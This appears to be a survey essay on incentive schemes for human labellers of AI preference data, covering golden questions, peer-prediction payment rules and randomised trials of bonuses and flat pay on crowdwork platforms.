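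Shah and Zhou instead use golden questions to discourage guessing. Suppose the company wants an answer only from people who are at least 80% sure. Each correct golden answer multiplies the bonus by 1/0.8 = 1.25, skipping leaves it unchanged and a wrong answer reduces it to zero. Answering with confidence p multiplies the expected bonus by p/0.8, so it is better than skipping only when p is above 80%. In Shah and Zhou's preliminary experiments on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which covered more than 900 worker-task pairs, error rates fell at the same or lower cost. An option to skip might suit people with no real view about a pair, but the rule assumes that every question has one correct answer. The rule is also harsh, because a careful labeller who answers ten golden questions and gets each right 98% of the time still loses the whole bonus in 18% of batches.

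### The Prolific experiment

In the companion paper *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) set two requirements for a golden question. Its answer must be clear enough that careful people agree on it, and it must look like the other items so that labellers treat it the same way. They find candidates automatically by picking the pairs on which a reward model is most certain. Among the most certain tenth of pairs, the model's choice matched the recorded label more than 90% of the time on most of the six datasets they tested.

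They then recruited 90 people through Prolific, a website that supplies research participants, and asked them which of two answers was safer. Each person judged nine pairs, two of which were checks. For 45 people, the checks were golden questions selected using the reward model. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with an added sentence telling them which answer to select, a common attention check in surveys. The researchers measured accuracy on the remaining seven pairs.

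| Type of check | Accuracy of people who passed both checks | Accuracy of people who failed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden questions | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Instructed checks | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The experiment tests how well the checks detect careless labellers. Everyone received the same base payment and could earn the same bonus, worth half the base, by answering both checks correctly. Without a group that worked for base pay alone, the results cannot show whether the bonus made anyone more careful. Liu, Cai and colleagues suggest that the wider gap may mean golden questions have more influence on behaviour, but it only shows that people who did badly on two safety comparisons also tended to do badly on seven others. Those people may have been careless or had a different idea of what "safer" means.

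The evidence on detection is also weak. With seven pairs each, one answer changes a person's score by 14 points. With groups this small, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 5 points between the two gaps, and the observed difference is 4.1. A flaw in the instructed checks could also have narrowed their gap. The task was to choose the safer answer, but one check, as printed in the appendix, added an instruction to select the more harmful one, so a careful person could fail it by following the main instructions.

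### Easy questions and copied answers

The seven ordinary pairs were nearly as easy as the golden questions. The researchers kept only pairs for which a reward model gave the recorded choice a probability above 90%, compared with above 99.99% for the golden questions. Golden questions must be easy and have agreed answers to work as a test, so their main limitation is that they reward care on pairs a reward model can already judge and leave unchecked the hard pairs, where more effort would help most.

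Both papers model workers as equally careful on every item, so their care on the golden questions would be representative of their care on the rest. If people skip whatever takes work, as in Xing's model of limited attention, a quick look may be enough to pass 95% of the golden questions. Full reading then raises the pass rate by only three percentage points, and the bonus has to be far larger than $2.08 to make it worthwhile. Workers can also learn to recognise golden questions and be careful only on those.

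A labeller who copies answers from a chatbot creates the same problem. If the chatbot gets 95% of the golden questions right, the minimum bonus in the example rises to 0.10 ÷ (0.1 × 0.03) = $33.33, and the company pays a careful labeller $3.27 a label in bonuses for care that costs $0.10. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, analyse labellers who can submit an AI assistant's suggestion as their own answer. They prove that under linear pay for accuracy, the payment needed to sustain a given level of effort grows at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the assistant's error rate. This result covers a fixed bonus for each golden question answered correctly, which is a form of linear pay. For more complicated rules, such as pass marks, they prove a weaker lower bound, but the required payment still increases without limit as p approaches zero.

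Their remedy is for the company to make the assistant display a known false answer on a small random share of tasks, and to pay a bonus to labellers who correct it. The incentive then depends on how often these tasks appear, not on how accurate the assistant is otherwise. In the running example, if copiers fail all of these checks and careful labellers pass 80%, a bonus of $1.25 is enough. Using simulated labellers who respond to pay exactly as the model assumes, Yin and colleagues estimate that their full method, which also chooses which items to label, reduces the budget for a given precision by 70% to 80%.

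A company can plant errors in its own assistant but not in a chatbot that a labeller has open in another window. Yin and colleagues suggest handling that case by choosing tasks that the AI cannot do correctly. Selecting golden questions by a reward model's certainty does nearly the opposite, because it picks the pairs an AI is most likely to get right. More useful checks would be pairs that fool a chatbot or a hasty reader but have an answer the company can establish, such as a pair in which one program passes the obvious tests but fails a hidden one. These checks cost more to produce and will need replacing as chatbots improve. They also need a correct answer, so for questions of taste a company would have to rely on repeated questions or on comparisons between labellers.

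## Theory: paying for agreement with other labellers

Questions of taste have no correct answer to check labels against, and repeating questions to test consistency doesn't catch a labeller who always picks the longer reply. The only other evidence is other people's labels. Economists use the term "peer prediction" for rules that base each person's pay only on how their report compares with other people's. *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (2022) lists data labelling, peer grading in education and customer reviews as typical uses.

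### Why simple agreement is not enough

The simplest rule, output agreement, pays a labeller $1 whenever her label matches that of a random peer who judged the same pair. *Peer Truth Serum* (2017) describes a case where this rule rewards honesty. A labeller prefers A and believes there is a 70% chance that her peer does too. If the peer is honest, saying A earns her $0.70 on average and saying B earns $0.30. Honesty is then an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can gain by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. This requires each labeller to think that a peer is more likely than not to share her preference.

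In another equilibrium, everyone picks the first answer on the screen, matches every time and earns $1 a label without reading anything. If careful labellers split 80:20 on each pair, two of them match only 68% of the time, and reading takes effort. When everyone else picks the first answer, a labeller who reads and answers honestly lowers her own pay. Shuffling the order on each person's screen cuts the match rate of this strategy to 50%, but labellers can switch to a shortcut that shuffling does not affect, such as picking the longer answer.

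### The Bayesian truth serum

In 2004 Drazen Prelec of MIT proposed the Bayesian truth serum, which asks each person for their own choice and a prediction of what share of others will make each choice. *creating truth telling* (2016) explains that an answer scores highly if it is more common than people predicted. The score is the logarithm of the actual share divided by the average predicted share, and a second score rewards accurate predictions. Suppose 30% choose A when the average prediction was 20%. A then scores ln(0.3/0.2) = 0.41 and B scores ln(0.7/0.8) = −0.13, although most people chose B. Honest answers score well because people can reasonably treat their own taste as evidence about other people's. People who prefer A expect A to be more popular than B's supporters do, so they also expect the average prediction for A to be too low. If everyone picks the first answer and predicts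 that everyone will, the actual and predicted shares are both 100% and the score is zero.

### The bonus-penalty rule

In *Carrot and Stick*, Chen and colleagues propose a rule that requires labellers to report only their labels. It uses three answers to the same request and three labellers, here called Ana, Ben and Cal.

1. Ana compares A with B and picks A.
2. The company finds a third answer, C, which Ben has compared with B and Cal has compared with A.
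3. Ana rejected B, so she gains two units if Ben also rejected B.
4. Ana chose A, so she loses two units if Cal rejected A.

Suppose Ana prefers A, and so expects 60% of people to choose C over B and 40% to choose C over A. If she answers honestly, she earns an average of 2 × 0.6 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.4 units. If she lies and says B, she gains 2 units when Ben chose B (40%) and loses 2 when Cal chose A (60%), for an average of −0.4. If she flips a coin, she averages zero. She also averages zero if everyone picks the first answer and the company shuffles the order.

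If care costs Ana $0.10 a label, as in the earlier examples, a unit must be worth at least $0.25, so she could gain or lose $0.50 on a single label. A company that cannot fine workers can add two units to every payment. Ana's incentives stay the same, but her average pay rises to $0.60 a label.

Ana's 60% and 40% come from an assumption called strong stochastic transitivity. Under this assumption, if most people prefer A to B and most prefer B to C, the majority for A over C is larger than either of the other two. The Bradley-Terry formula has this property. If 60% prefer A to B and 60% prefer B to C, it gives 69% for A over C. An example in the appendix breaks the assumption: people agree 90% of the time about answers that are next to each other in the true ranking but only 60% of the time about the best and the worst. Honest reporting then loses about 0.21 units a label on average. Xing's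 example of limited attention also breaks the assumption, because the majority for A over C is no larger than the majority for A over B.

The formula comes from earlier rules for batches of similar questions, which *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) extended to questions with more than two possible answers. In the original version, a labeller gains by matching a peer on the same question and loses by matching the peer's answer to a different question, which cancels the reward for always giving the popular answer. *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* proves that, for questions with two possible answers, labellers who adjust to their past pay in certain ways converge on honesty under a rule of this type. But the earlier rules assume that all questions are statistically alike in advance, which is not true of comparisons among A, B and C because each result gives information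 about the others.

Chen and colleagues prove that their rule is "symmetrically strongly truthful", meaning that honesty is an equilibrium and that no equilibrium in which all labellers use the same strategy pays more. Labellers would earn exactly as much if they all reported the opposite of what they prefer. No rule can distinguish this from honesty without outside information, though labellers have no obvious reason to do it. The guarantee does not cover equilibria in which labellers use different strategies, but Chen and colleagues think these would take too much coordination to arise naturally.

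A more serious gap is that the model leaves out shared shortcuts, because its labellers can respond only to their own preferences. If everyone picks the longer answer, their labels form a consistent ranking. Ana then gains two units whenever C's length falls between those of A and B, which happens a third of the time, and otherwise breaks even. She averages 0.67 units without reading the answers, compared with 0.4 for labelling carefully and honestly in the example above.

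### Paying for agreement between rankings

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, go back to paying for agreement but ask labellers to rank several answers at once. Pay depends on the Kendall tau distance between two rankings, which is the number of pairs that they order differently. If a labeller ranks M answers and is at distance d from a peer, she scores

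$$\frac{M(M-1)}{2} - 2d,$$

or one point for each pair on which they agree, minus one for each on which they disagree. Four answers make six pairs, so a labeller who differs from her peer on one pair scores 4, and one with the reverse ranking scores −6. The basic version adds up her scores against all her peers.

Paying for agreement is safer with rankings than with ratings. A reviewer who expects colleagues to rate nearly everything "acceptable" gains by doing the same, even for weak work. Rankings have no such default, because something has to come last. Under the model's assumptions, no answer is the favourite in advance, and each labeller sees a noisy version of one true order. The noise is more likely to leave two answers in the right order than to swap them. A labeller who prefers A to B should therefore expect a peer to agree, whatever else she noticed about the answers.

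The main advance is for labellers who care about more than average pay, such as those who dislike risk or mostly want to stay above the minimum score for being rehired. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, observed that no existing peer-based rule naturally kept honesty optimal for such people without strong assumptions. Under the Kendall tau rule, an honest labeller has at least as good a chance as a dishonest one of earning any given sum or more, so honesty is best for anyone who prefers more money to less. The proof corrects a false ranking one neighbouring pair at a time. Peers are more likely to agree with each correction than to disagree, so each correction makes higher pay more likely.

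The rule also allows some labellers to be more accurate than others, which the bonus-penalty model does not. When each labeller ranks only some of the answers, the company should score each one against a single random peer, because adding up scores from several peers of unequal accuracy can make an honest labeller more likely to get the lowest payment.

These guarantees assume that the peers are honest. If everyone submits the same fixed ranking, they all agree perfectly. The 2026 paper proposes shuffling and rephrasing the answers for each labeller, so that nobody can coordinate on "the first one". Honesty then pays best, though reversing every ranking pays the same. This assumes that labellers have nothing else to coordinate on, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the rule would work less well if, for example, people ranked peer reviews by the authors' institutions. They also prove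 that if the assumption about noise fails, in some cases no fixed rule that compares a report with a peer's can make honesty an equilibrium.

A third proposal, from Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan's 2025 workshop paper *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, is less developed. They model both effort and honesty in pairwise labels and define three properties of a good rule. Broadly, it should rule out equilibria where nobody looks at the answers, make honesty a best response, and reward effort. In their abstract, they say only that they "hope to prove" that their rule, Acyclic Peer Agreement, can satisfy all three.

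### Tests on sushi rankings

Researchers tested the bonus-penalty and Kendall tau rules on SUSHI, an existing dataset in which people ranked ten kinds of sushi. They calculated what people would have been paid under each rule, then replaced some rankings with random ones and calculated again.

Strong transitivity held for 77% of the possible sets of three kinds of sushi. Under the bonus-penalty rule, the 5,000 people in the full dataset would have earned an average of 0.138 units per comparison, while random answers would have earned about zero. After averaging 100 payments per person, 21.5% of people would have made no gain. By a rough calculation, luck alone would leave about 17% without a gain, so most of these people were probably unlucky and a few probably had unusual tastes. If chatbot labels varied as much as tastes in sushi, a unit would have to be worth $0.72 for the average payment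 to cover $0.10 worth of effort per label, and a labeller could gain or lose $1.45 on one label.

For the Kendall tau rule, the researchers first simulated groups of 25 labellers ranking 30 items. Honest rankings were more likely to reach each level of pay, as the theory predicts. With groups of 25 real sushi rankings, this was true at most levels of pay but not all. Average pay also fell as the researchers scrambled one person's ranking more.

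Both tests show that real preferences would earn more than random answers, but not that anyone would take more care to earn the difference. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) write in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that experiments with paid participants have had mixed results.

### Pressure on minority tastes

The models above treat disagreement as noise around a common view. Suppose instead that 70% of labellers prefer B, and a labeller who prefers A knows this. Under output agreement, she wins $1 only 30% of the time if she is honest and 70% of the time if she lies. If half of the minority switches, the recorded share for B rises from 70% to 85%, and the score gap that a reward model learns rises from 0.85 to 1.73. If the whole minority switches, the data no longer records its preferences and the labels look perfectly reliable. The incentive to lie is stronger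 in systems that take a deposit from voters who disagree with the majority.

The bonus-penalty rule has the same weakness. Suppose Ana still prefers A but knows that most people like B better, so she expects 40% to choose C over B and 60% to choose C over A. These figures reverse her earlier ones, so honesty now earns −0.4 units and lying earns 0.4. Chen and colleagues give the example of an early adopter of phone technology whose pay depends on two people who wait for it to become cheap and stable. They consider their rule reasonable for items with widely agreed rankings, and give the quality of language model outputs as an example. That example looks optimistic, given that labellers in MultiPref preferred different answers on 39% of pairs.

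*Peer Truth Serum* reports a proof that no payment rule that asks only for the answer can make people report honestly in every case. Under such a rule, a labeller's pay depends only on what she reports and what other people report. If two labellers have identical expectations about everyone else's reports, but one prefers A and the other prefers B, any given report earns both of them the same amount on average. The same report therefore pays best for both, and it is dishonest for one of them.

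A rule can at best make these two people indifferent between the answers. One rule in Gao and colleagues' survey divides the reward for a match by how common the answer is. In the 70:30 example, a match on A would pay $1/0.3 and a match on B $1/0.7, so either answer earns $1 on average. The minority labeller no longer gains by lying, but nobody gains by reading the answers. Peer-based pay gives a labeller a reason to be honest only when her own preference changes how she expects others to answer. This is plausible for someone new to the work, but less so for someone who has labelled thousands of pairs and seen which labels earned money.

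### Similar peers and separate predictions

Matching labellers with similar peers addresses the cause, because a labeller can then expect her own group to agree with her. Chen and colleagues propose a version of the bonus-penalty rule for social networks, in which a person gains by giving the same answer as a friend and loses by giving the same answer as someone who is not a friend. They tested it on 1,892 users of the music site Last.fm, asking whether each user listened to a given artist. For Lady Gaga, honest answers would have earned 0.37 units on average and random ones almost nothing. For the Beatles, honest answers would have earned 0.14. The rule did worse for less popular artists, and the researchers note that it cannot give an effective incentive when only one person listens to an artist. Very small minorities would therefore still be at a disadvantage.

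A labelling company usually doesn't know which of its workers are friends. *The Square Root Agreement Rule for Incentivizing Truthful Feedback on Online Platforms* (2015) mentions later work that sorts labellers into clusters when the population is mixed. But if the company forms the clusters from the labels it pays for, a labeller might earn more by answering like a member of a larger or more predictable group.

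Asking for predictions separately, as the Bayesian truth serum does, helps if people underestimate the minority. When 30% prefer A and the average prediction is 20%, the minority answer scores higher. If everyone correctly predicts 30%, both answers score ln(1) = 0 and labellers are indifferent again. Honesty is also guaranteed to be the best strategy only on average across the questions a labeller might face, as *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) explains in adapting the method to language models. In its example, 90% of people hold one view, although predictions were close to an even split. Always giving that view scores 0.59, while reporting honestly scores 0.37 on average. A labeller who is unusually good at judging what crowds like could therefore earn more by conforming.

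The method also requires a second question for each pair. According to Gao and colleagues, the original version guarantees an honest equilibrium only with an infinite number of participants, though later versions work with small groups. Many peer-based rules also assume that everyone starts with the same beliefs about how opinions are distributed. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which applies peer prediction to language models, calls this assumption the biggest barrier to practical use and argues that a large and diverse pool of participants can make up for it.

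### Adding random checks

A company can also compare some labels with those of a trusted evaluator. Gao and colleagues studied this for peer grading, where students mark each other's essays and teaching assistants can re-mark a few. In their model, a student can read the essay or, with almost no effort, glance at its length, formatting and grammar.

They prove that, without any checks, no rule that works without prior knowledge of how opinions are distributed can guarantee that careful work is the best-paid equilibrium. Such a rule uses only the reports, so if the easy clue happens to follow the same statistical pattern across students as their careful judgements do, both earn the same pay. All the students are then better off using the clue, because it takes no effort. For preference labels, the equivalent is a shared shortcut such as picking the longer answer.

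Gao and colleagues then compared flat pay with peer-based pay for the work that nobody checks. For all the rules of this general type that they knew of, peer-based pay required at least as many checks as flat pay, even though it uses extra information. Its guarantee was also weaker. With enough checks, flat pay makes careful work a student's best choice whatever the other students do, while peer-based pay, with the same number of checks or more, ensures only that careful work by everyone pays better than the other equilibria.

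The labelling company from the earlier examples checks 10% of labels against an expert and pays $3.33 for each check passed. This just covers the $0.10 a label that care costs, provided a shortcut passes no more checks than coin flips would. Suppose the company now adds $0.20 for each unchecked label that matches a peer's. If everyone else picks the longer answer, a labeller who does the same always matches, while a careful one matches half the time and earns about $0.09 less per label from matching, so care is no longer worth its cost. To make it worthwhile again, the company has to check 18% of labels. If careful labellers match one another 80% of the time, as often as they match the expert, the company has to check about 13.5% of labels just for labellers to do as well when everyone is careful as when everyone takes the shortcut.

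This comparison counts only the number of checks. Gao and colleagues treat the rewards as free, which is reasonable for grades or points but not for wages, so a company would also have to compare the total cost. They mention one arrangement that avoids the problem by placing students in layers. Trusted evaluators check the top layer, and the pay of each lower layer depends on agreement with other students. Honest work is then the only equilibrium, provided the top layer has enough incentive and all the students know their layer.

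Random checks can make shortcuts unprofitable, but they do not protect minority tastes. A labeller who prefers A but knows that the trusted evaluator probably prefers B still has a reason to say B. The company could instead check only questions of fact and pay a flat sum for questions of taste. Labellers would then have no financial reason to lie about their tastes, but they would have a reason to think carefully about questions of taste only if they could not tell which questions the company might check.

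## Randomised trials of higher pay and performance bonuses

The contracts and scoring rules above rely on people taking more care when care pays better. Researchers have tested this by randomly assigning workers to different kinds of pay, mostly on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where clients post small jobs and workers choose among them. Clients can reject finished work, which leaves the worker unpaid and lowers their approval rate, and many jobs are open only to workers with a high rate. Most of the trials used proofreading, picture puzzles and similar tasks, and few involved anything like preference labelling.

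### Higher flat pay

*Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"* (Mason and Watts, 2009) reports an early trial in which workers earned 1, 5 or 10 cents for each set of shuffled traffic-camera pictures they put back in order. They could do as many sets as they liked. Mason and Watts advertised every job at 1 cent and added the rest later, so that the higher rates would not attract different people. Better-paid workers sorted more sets, but no more accurately. The Penn Gazette mentions a bonus for accuracy, but scholarly accounts of the trial describe a fixed payment for each task.

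Workers were asked afterwards what the job should have paid. Those who got 1 cent said 5 cents on average, those who got 5 said 8, and those who got 10 said 13, so each group felt underpaid by an average of 3 or 4 cents. If people judge pay against whatever they were first offered, a generous rate may soon feel ordinary. In a second experiment, with word puzzles, the quality of the work depended more on how much people enjoyed such puzzles than on the pay rate.

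Yin, Chen and Sun (2013), in *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets*, consider this unsurprising. Pay per task already rewards working fast, and a higher rate increases the earnings a worker gives up for each minute spent checking.

### The proofreading trial

Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, ran the most thorough trials of performance bonuses. In the first, 1,000 workers proofread an article of 500 to 700 words in which the researchers had planted 20 spelling mistakes. All of them accepted the job for $0.50 before learning anything else about the pay. The researchers then divided them at random into six groups, combining three bonus arrangements with two versions of the base pay:

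- A third of the workers heard nothing about a bonus, a third received an extra $1 whatever they did, and a third earned $1 if they found at least 75% of the mistakes that other workers found.
- Half of the workers also learned that finding a single mistake would guarantee their base pay. The first mistake always came before the third line.

Without the guarantee, workers offered a performance bonus found 1.3 more mistakes on average than workers with no bonus. Workers who received the extra $1 unconditionally also found 1.3 more. The performance bonus was cheaper because only about 47% of workers earned it. It cost about $0.36 for each extra mistake found, against $0.77 for the unconditional payment.

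Workers with no bonus found 1.5 fewer mistakes when their base pay was guaranteed, and those with the unconditional $1 found 1.3 fewer. The guarantee made no clear difference to workers who were trying to earn the performance bonus. The evidence for each of these effects is moderate, with corrected one-sided p-values between 0.015 and 0.042, but the performance bonus also helped in a later trial with new workers.

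Ho and colleagues conclude that flat pay on Mechanical Turk is already partly a performance payment, because workers fear rejection. They add this fear to the usual contract model. A worker chooses the quality q that maximises

$$w \cdot \Pr(\text{base} \mid q) + b \cdot \Pr(\text{bonus} \mid q) - c(q),$$

where w is the base pay, b the bonus and c(q) the cost of working to that quality. The probabilities are the worker's own guesses. Suppose a worker thinks that the client will certainly accept careful work but has a 60% chance of accepting careless work. With base pay of $0.50, care is worth 0.4 × $0.50 = $0.20 to her. If it costs her $0.40 in effort, she will be careless. An extra $1 that she also expects to lose on rejection raises the value of care to $0.60, so she becomes careful, although nobody has offered to pay for quality. If the client guarantees her pay, care is worth nothing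 to her at any rate.

This explains most of the results, but probably not all. Under the model, an unconditional $1 should make no difference when workers have a guarantee. Judging by the reported averages, it still added about 1.5 mistakes found. Workers with only the guarantee found 1.5 fewer mistakes than those on ordinary flat pay, while workers who also got the extra $1 found roughly as many as those on flat pay. Some workers may not have believed the guarantee, or they may have worked harder because the pay seemed fair. Telling people that one mistake is enough may also have suggested that the client didn't want much more.

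The fear of rejection also affects how to read other Mechanical Turk trials that compare a bonus with flat pay, because workers in both groups risk having their work rejected. By the same subtraction, workers offered the performance bonus found roughly 2.8 more mistakes, or 14% of those planted, than workers with guaranteed pay. A company whose labellers know their work won't be rejected might therefore gain more from a bonus than the headline result suggests.

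### The size of the bonus and the pass mark

In a follow-up trial with 451 workers on the same proofreading task, Ho and colleagues offered a bonus of $0.05, $0.50 or $1 for reaching the 75% mark. The 5-cent bonus, a tenth of the base pay, did not improve the work. The larger bonuses did, but raising the bonus from $0.50 to $1 added little. Across the whole range, workers found 1.4 more mistakes for each extra dollar of bonus.

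This helps to explain some earlier failures. Shaw, Horton and Chen's trial of fourteen incentive schemes found little benefit from performance bonuses, but it offered only 3 cents on top of 30. Yin, Chen and Sun had the opposite problem, because even their smallest bonus was four times the base pay. They paid 1 cent per task plus a bonus of 4, 8, 16 or 32 cents, and had no group without a bonus.

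The workers each did two tasks in a row. In one experiment, they clicked alternating buttons and earned the bonus for more than 400 correct clicks in three minutes. In the other, they had to find all five differences between two pictures. The analysis included 100 workers for each of ten combinations of first and second bonus. When the bonus stayed the same for both tasks, its size had no detectable effect on the quality of the work or the time people spent on the pictures.

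Changing the bonus between tasks did affect performance. Workers whose bonus rose from 4 cents to 32 improved by 49 more clicks, or 0.3 more differences spotted, than workers who stayed at 4. A cut from 32 cents to 4 had a larger effect on the picture task. Performance fell by 0.76 differences relative to workers who stayed at 32 cents, and by 0.62 relative to those who had been on 4 cents all along. A company that introduces a generous bonus and then withdraws it could therefore end up with worse labels than if it had started with a low one. The analysis excluded the roughly one-fifth of participants who could not say afterwards whether their bonus had changed, so the effect on an ordinary workforce may be smaller.

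The pass mark seems to matter less than the size of the bonus, as long as the mark is below 100%. In a trial with 585 workers, Ho and colleagues offered a $1 bonus for finding at least 25%, 75% or 100% of the mistakes that others found, or for finding at least five. Compared with the flat-pay group, workers found 1.1 more mistakes with the 25% mark and 1.2 more with the 75% mark. The 100% mark produced no clear gain, perhaps because some workers gave up.

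Oddly, workers in the "at least five" group found 1.9 fewer mistakes than those with the 25% rule. The two rules were practically the same, since a quarter of the 20 mistakes is five. The difference implies that workers with a target of five found about 0.8 fewer mistakes than workers with no bonus. They read as far down the page as the others, so they did not simply stop at five. Nobody knew how many mistakes there were, so workers with the percentage rule may have guessed that they needed far more than five. An announced target can evidently lower performance if it is too easy, which is a reason not to tell labellers that, say, six correct golden questions out of ten will earn the bonus.

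### Tasks that reward effort

Bonuses improved performance on two of the four tasks that Ho and colleagues tried. The second was a picture task with 20 pairs, half of them identical and half with small differences. Workers had to identify which pairs were identical, and they earned the bonus if they got at least 80% right, which someone guessing at random would do about once in 170 attempts. The researchers assigned 800 people to four groups before inviting them, because a better-paid job attracts more applicants. People offered the $1 performance bonus did better than everyone else, including those who got the same $1 unconditionally. Workers did equally well whether they learned of the unconditional $1 before or after accepting the job, so gratitude for a surprise doesn't explain why higher pay helped.

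| Task | Workers | Result on flat pay | Effect of a $1 performance bonus | Extra quality per extra minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proofreading | 1,000 | comparison group | 1.3 more mistakes found | 0.42 mistakes |
| Comparing pictures | 800 invited | comparison group | more pairs judged correctly | 0.17 pairs |
| Transcribing handwriting | 220 | 95.2% of words correct | no clear effect | none detected |
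| Transcribing accented speech | 400 | 75.4% of words correct | no clear effect at any of three pass marks | none detected |

The two failures had different causes. Most of the handwriting was easy, and more than 90% of workers read most words correctly without a bonus, so there was little room to improve. Even on the harder of the two samples, accuracy rose only from 92.3% to 93.5%. The recordings left plenty of room, but a person who can't make out a word in an unfamiliar accent may not hear it any better after listening again.

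Ho and colleagues call a task effort-responsive if trying harder produces better work. To test for this before offering a bonus, they propose that a client run a small pilot on flat pay and plot the time each worker spent against the quality of the result. If slower workers do better, a bonus may help. Proofreaders found 0.42 more mistakes on average for each extra minute they spent, so if the extra time caused the improvement, finding 1.3 more mistakes would take about three extra minutes.

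In the pilot, workers chose their own pace, and careful people may be both slower and better at the task. Time is also a crude measure of effort because it includes distraction. Four tasks are too few to establish a rule, as the researchers more or less acknowledge by calling their evidence correlational. A client could get firmer evidence by randomly requiring some workers to spend longer on each item.

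Camerer and Hogarth's 1999 review of 74 papers found that performance pay improved average results on tasks where effort helps, such as remembering items, clerical work and some kinds of problem-solving. In many other experiments, the size of the payment made little or no difference. When payment did help, the improvement usually came from moving from no payment to a small one, and larger amounts added little. Harris's 2011 Mechanical Turk study of recruitment is closer to labelling, because its workers judged how relevant résumés were to a job. Performance pay improved the quality of their judgements, and they took longer to make them.

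### Small rewards that reduce effort

In *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000), Gneezy and Rustichini gave students 50 questions from IQ tests. Students offered a large enough bonus for correct answers scored higher than students offered nothing, but those offered a very small bonus scored lower. The usual explanation is that people have their own reasons to do well, such as enjoyment, pride or a sense of responsibility, and that a payment can displace these motives, an effect economists call crowding out. If the payment is too small to make up for the lost motivation, effort falls.

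Ho and colleagues cite two papers that dispute this account, a 1994 meta-analysis by Cameron and Pierce and a 1996 article in which Eisenberger and Cameron ask whether the harm done by rewards is "reality or myth". Both came before the IQ experiment, so they dispute the general theory and not that result. The fair-wage hypothesis, which Yin, Chen and Sun discuss, offers another explanation for the result. It holds that people put in less effort when they are paid less than they think the work is worth. A tiny bonus could look like an insultingly low wage without making the puzzle less enjoyable.

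The trials on Mechanical Turk provide little evidence on which is right. The 5-cent bonus in the proofreading trial did not clearly reduce quality, but those workers had come to earn money and probably had less intrinsic motivation to lose. Crowding out is more likely among people who label without pay. A chatbot user who compares two answers out of curiosity, or to help improve the product, might stop if the company offered a cent per vote.

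People who work for money also have other motives. Chandler and Kapelner (2012), in *Breaking Monotony with Meaning*, hired about 2,500 workers to label medical images. They told some that they were marking tumour cells to help medical researchers, gave others no explanation, and told the rest that their labels would be discarded. Workers who knew the medical purpose did more work than those given no explanation, but their work was not significantly more accurate. Those who expected their labels to be discarded did about as much work as those given no explanation, but did it less well. So a company may be able to prevent some carelessness at no cost by telling labellers that someone uses their answers.

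Yin, Chen and Sun cite experiments by Ariely and colleagues in which very large bonuses made people perform worse, mostly on tasks that relied on intuition and simple skills. Labellers are unlikely to be offered bonuses that large.

### Volunteers and three kinds of flat pay

Most labels on public comparison sites come from volunteers, so it would help to know how volunteers compare with paid workers. Mao, Kamar and colleagues came closest to measuring this in *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay* (2013). They used Planet Hunters, a project in which volunteers look at graphs of a star's brightness and mark the dips that occur when a planet passes in front of it. The researchers gave workers on Mechanical Turk 1,000 graphs that volunteers had already examined. Project scientists had added artificial dips to 250 of these graphs, so the researchers knew the right answers for them.

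In this trial, 356 workers were randomly assigned to be paid per graph, per minute or per mark. None of the schemes paid for accuracy. In the table, precision is the share of a worker's marks that were correct, and recall is the share of the artificial dips that the worker marked.

| Group | Average pay per hour | Seconds per graph | Marks per graph | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
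| Volunteers | none | 50 | 1.25 | 65.6% | 51.8% |
| Paid 3.31 cents per graph | $5.58 | 21 | 1.38 | 66.0% | 45.4% |
| Paid 8 cents per minute | $4.80 | 35 | 1.35 | 71.3% | 49.7% |
| Paid 1.97 cents per mark | $4.80 | 28 | 1.90 | 63.5% | 48.5% |

People paid by the minute spent over 60% longer on each graph than those paid by the graph, and they were more accurate on both measures. Both groups earned similar amounts per hour, so the difference came from what they were paid for. Each graph cost about 4.6 cents when workers were paid by the minute, 40% more than when they were paid by the graph. Workers paid by the mark drew about 40% more marks than those paid by the minute, and more of their marks were wrong. They need not have cheated, because it is easy to see a dip in an ambiguous graph when each dip earns money.

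Paid workers roughly matched the volunteers overall, but the volunteers' performance declined less as the dips became fainter. On the easiest graphs, the volunteers' marks were less precise than those of workers paid by the graph or by the minute. On the hardest graphs, the volunteers' marks were more precise than those of workers paid by the graph or by the mark, and workers paid by the graph had by far the worst recall.

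This comparison with volunteers was not randomised. Planet Hunters attracts keen amateur astronomers as well as people who visit once, and all of them chose to be there. The volunteers also used a different tutorial and screen, and may have spent some of their 50 seconds on extra questions. The results show that unpaid people who care about a subject can do as well as paid strangers, but they leave open what would happen if a company stopped paying its workers or started paying its volunteers.

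The comparison between the three kinds of pay is much stronger, and it applies directly to preference labels. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a project that simulates human feedback, paid its human labellers $0.25 a pair for work expected to take up to a minute, aiming for $15 an hour. A labeller who spends 30 seconds on each pair earns $30 an hour. Hourly pay removes this incentive to rush without anyone having to decide which labels are right, but it needs some control on idleness, such as Mao and colleagues' rule of ending a session after three minutes without activity.

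The workers also cared about more than the pay shown on screen. Many of those who stopped early said they were unsure whether their work was good enough. Some were afraid of rejection, and others did not want to give the client bad data. Very few mentioned reaching an earnings target.

### Trials on AI data since 2022

No trial published since 2022 appears to have randomly varied how much people were paid to judge AI outputs, although a small one could easily have gone unnoticed. The closest studies either used a different task or, like the golden-question experiment by Liu and colleagues, gave all participants the same incentive.

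*Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (2023) tested extra pay on a simpler kind of labelling. In the study, 307 people labelled images under either precise rules or looser standards, with or without extra pay for accuracy. The extra pay raised accuracy by 3%. The group with both precise rules and the bonus was the most accurate and also the slowest, at 3.4 seconds an image. The fastest group, with loose standards and no bonus, took about 2.6 seconds. Like the older trials, the study found a real but modest improvement that took extra time.

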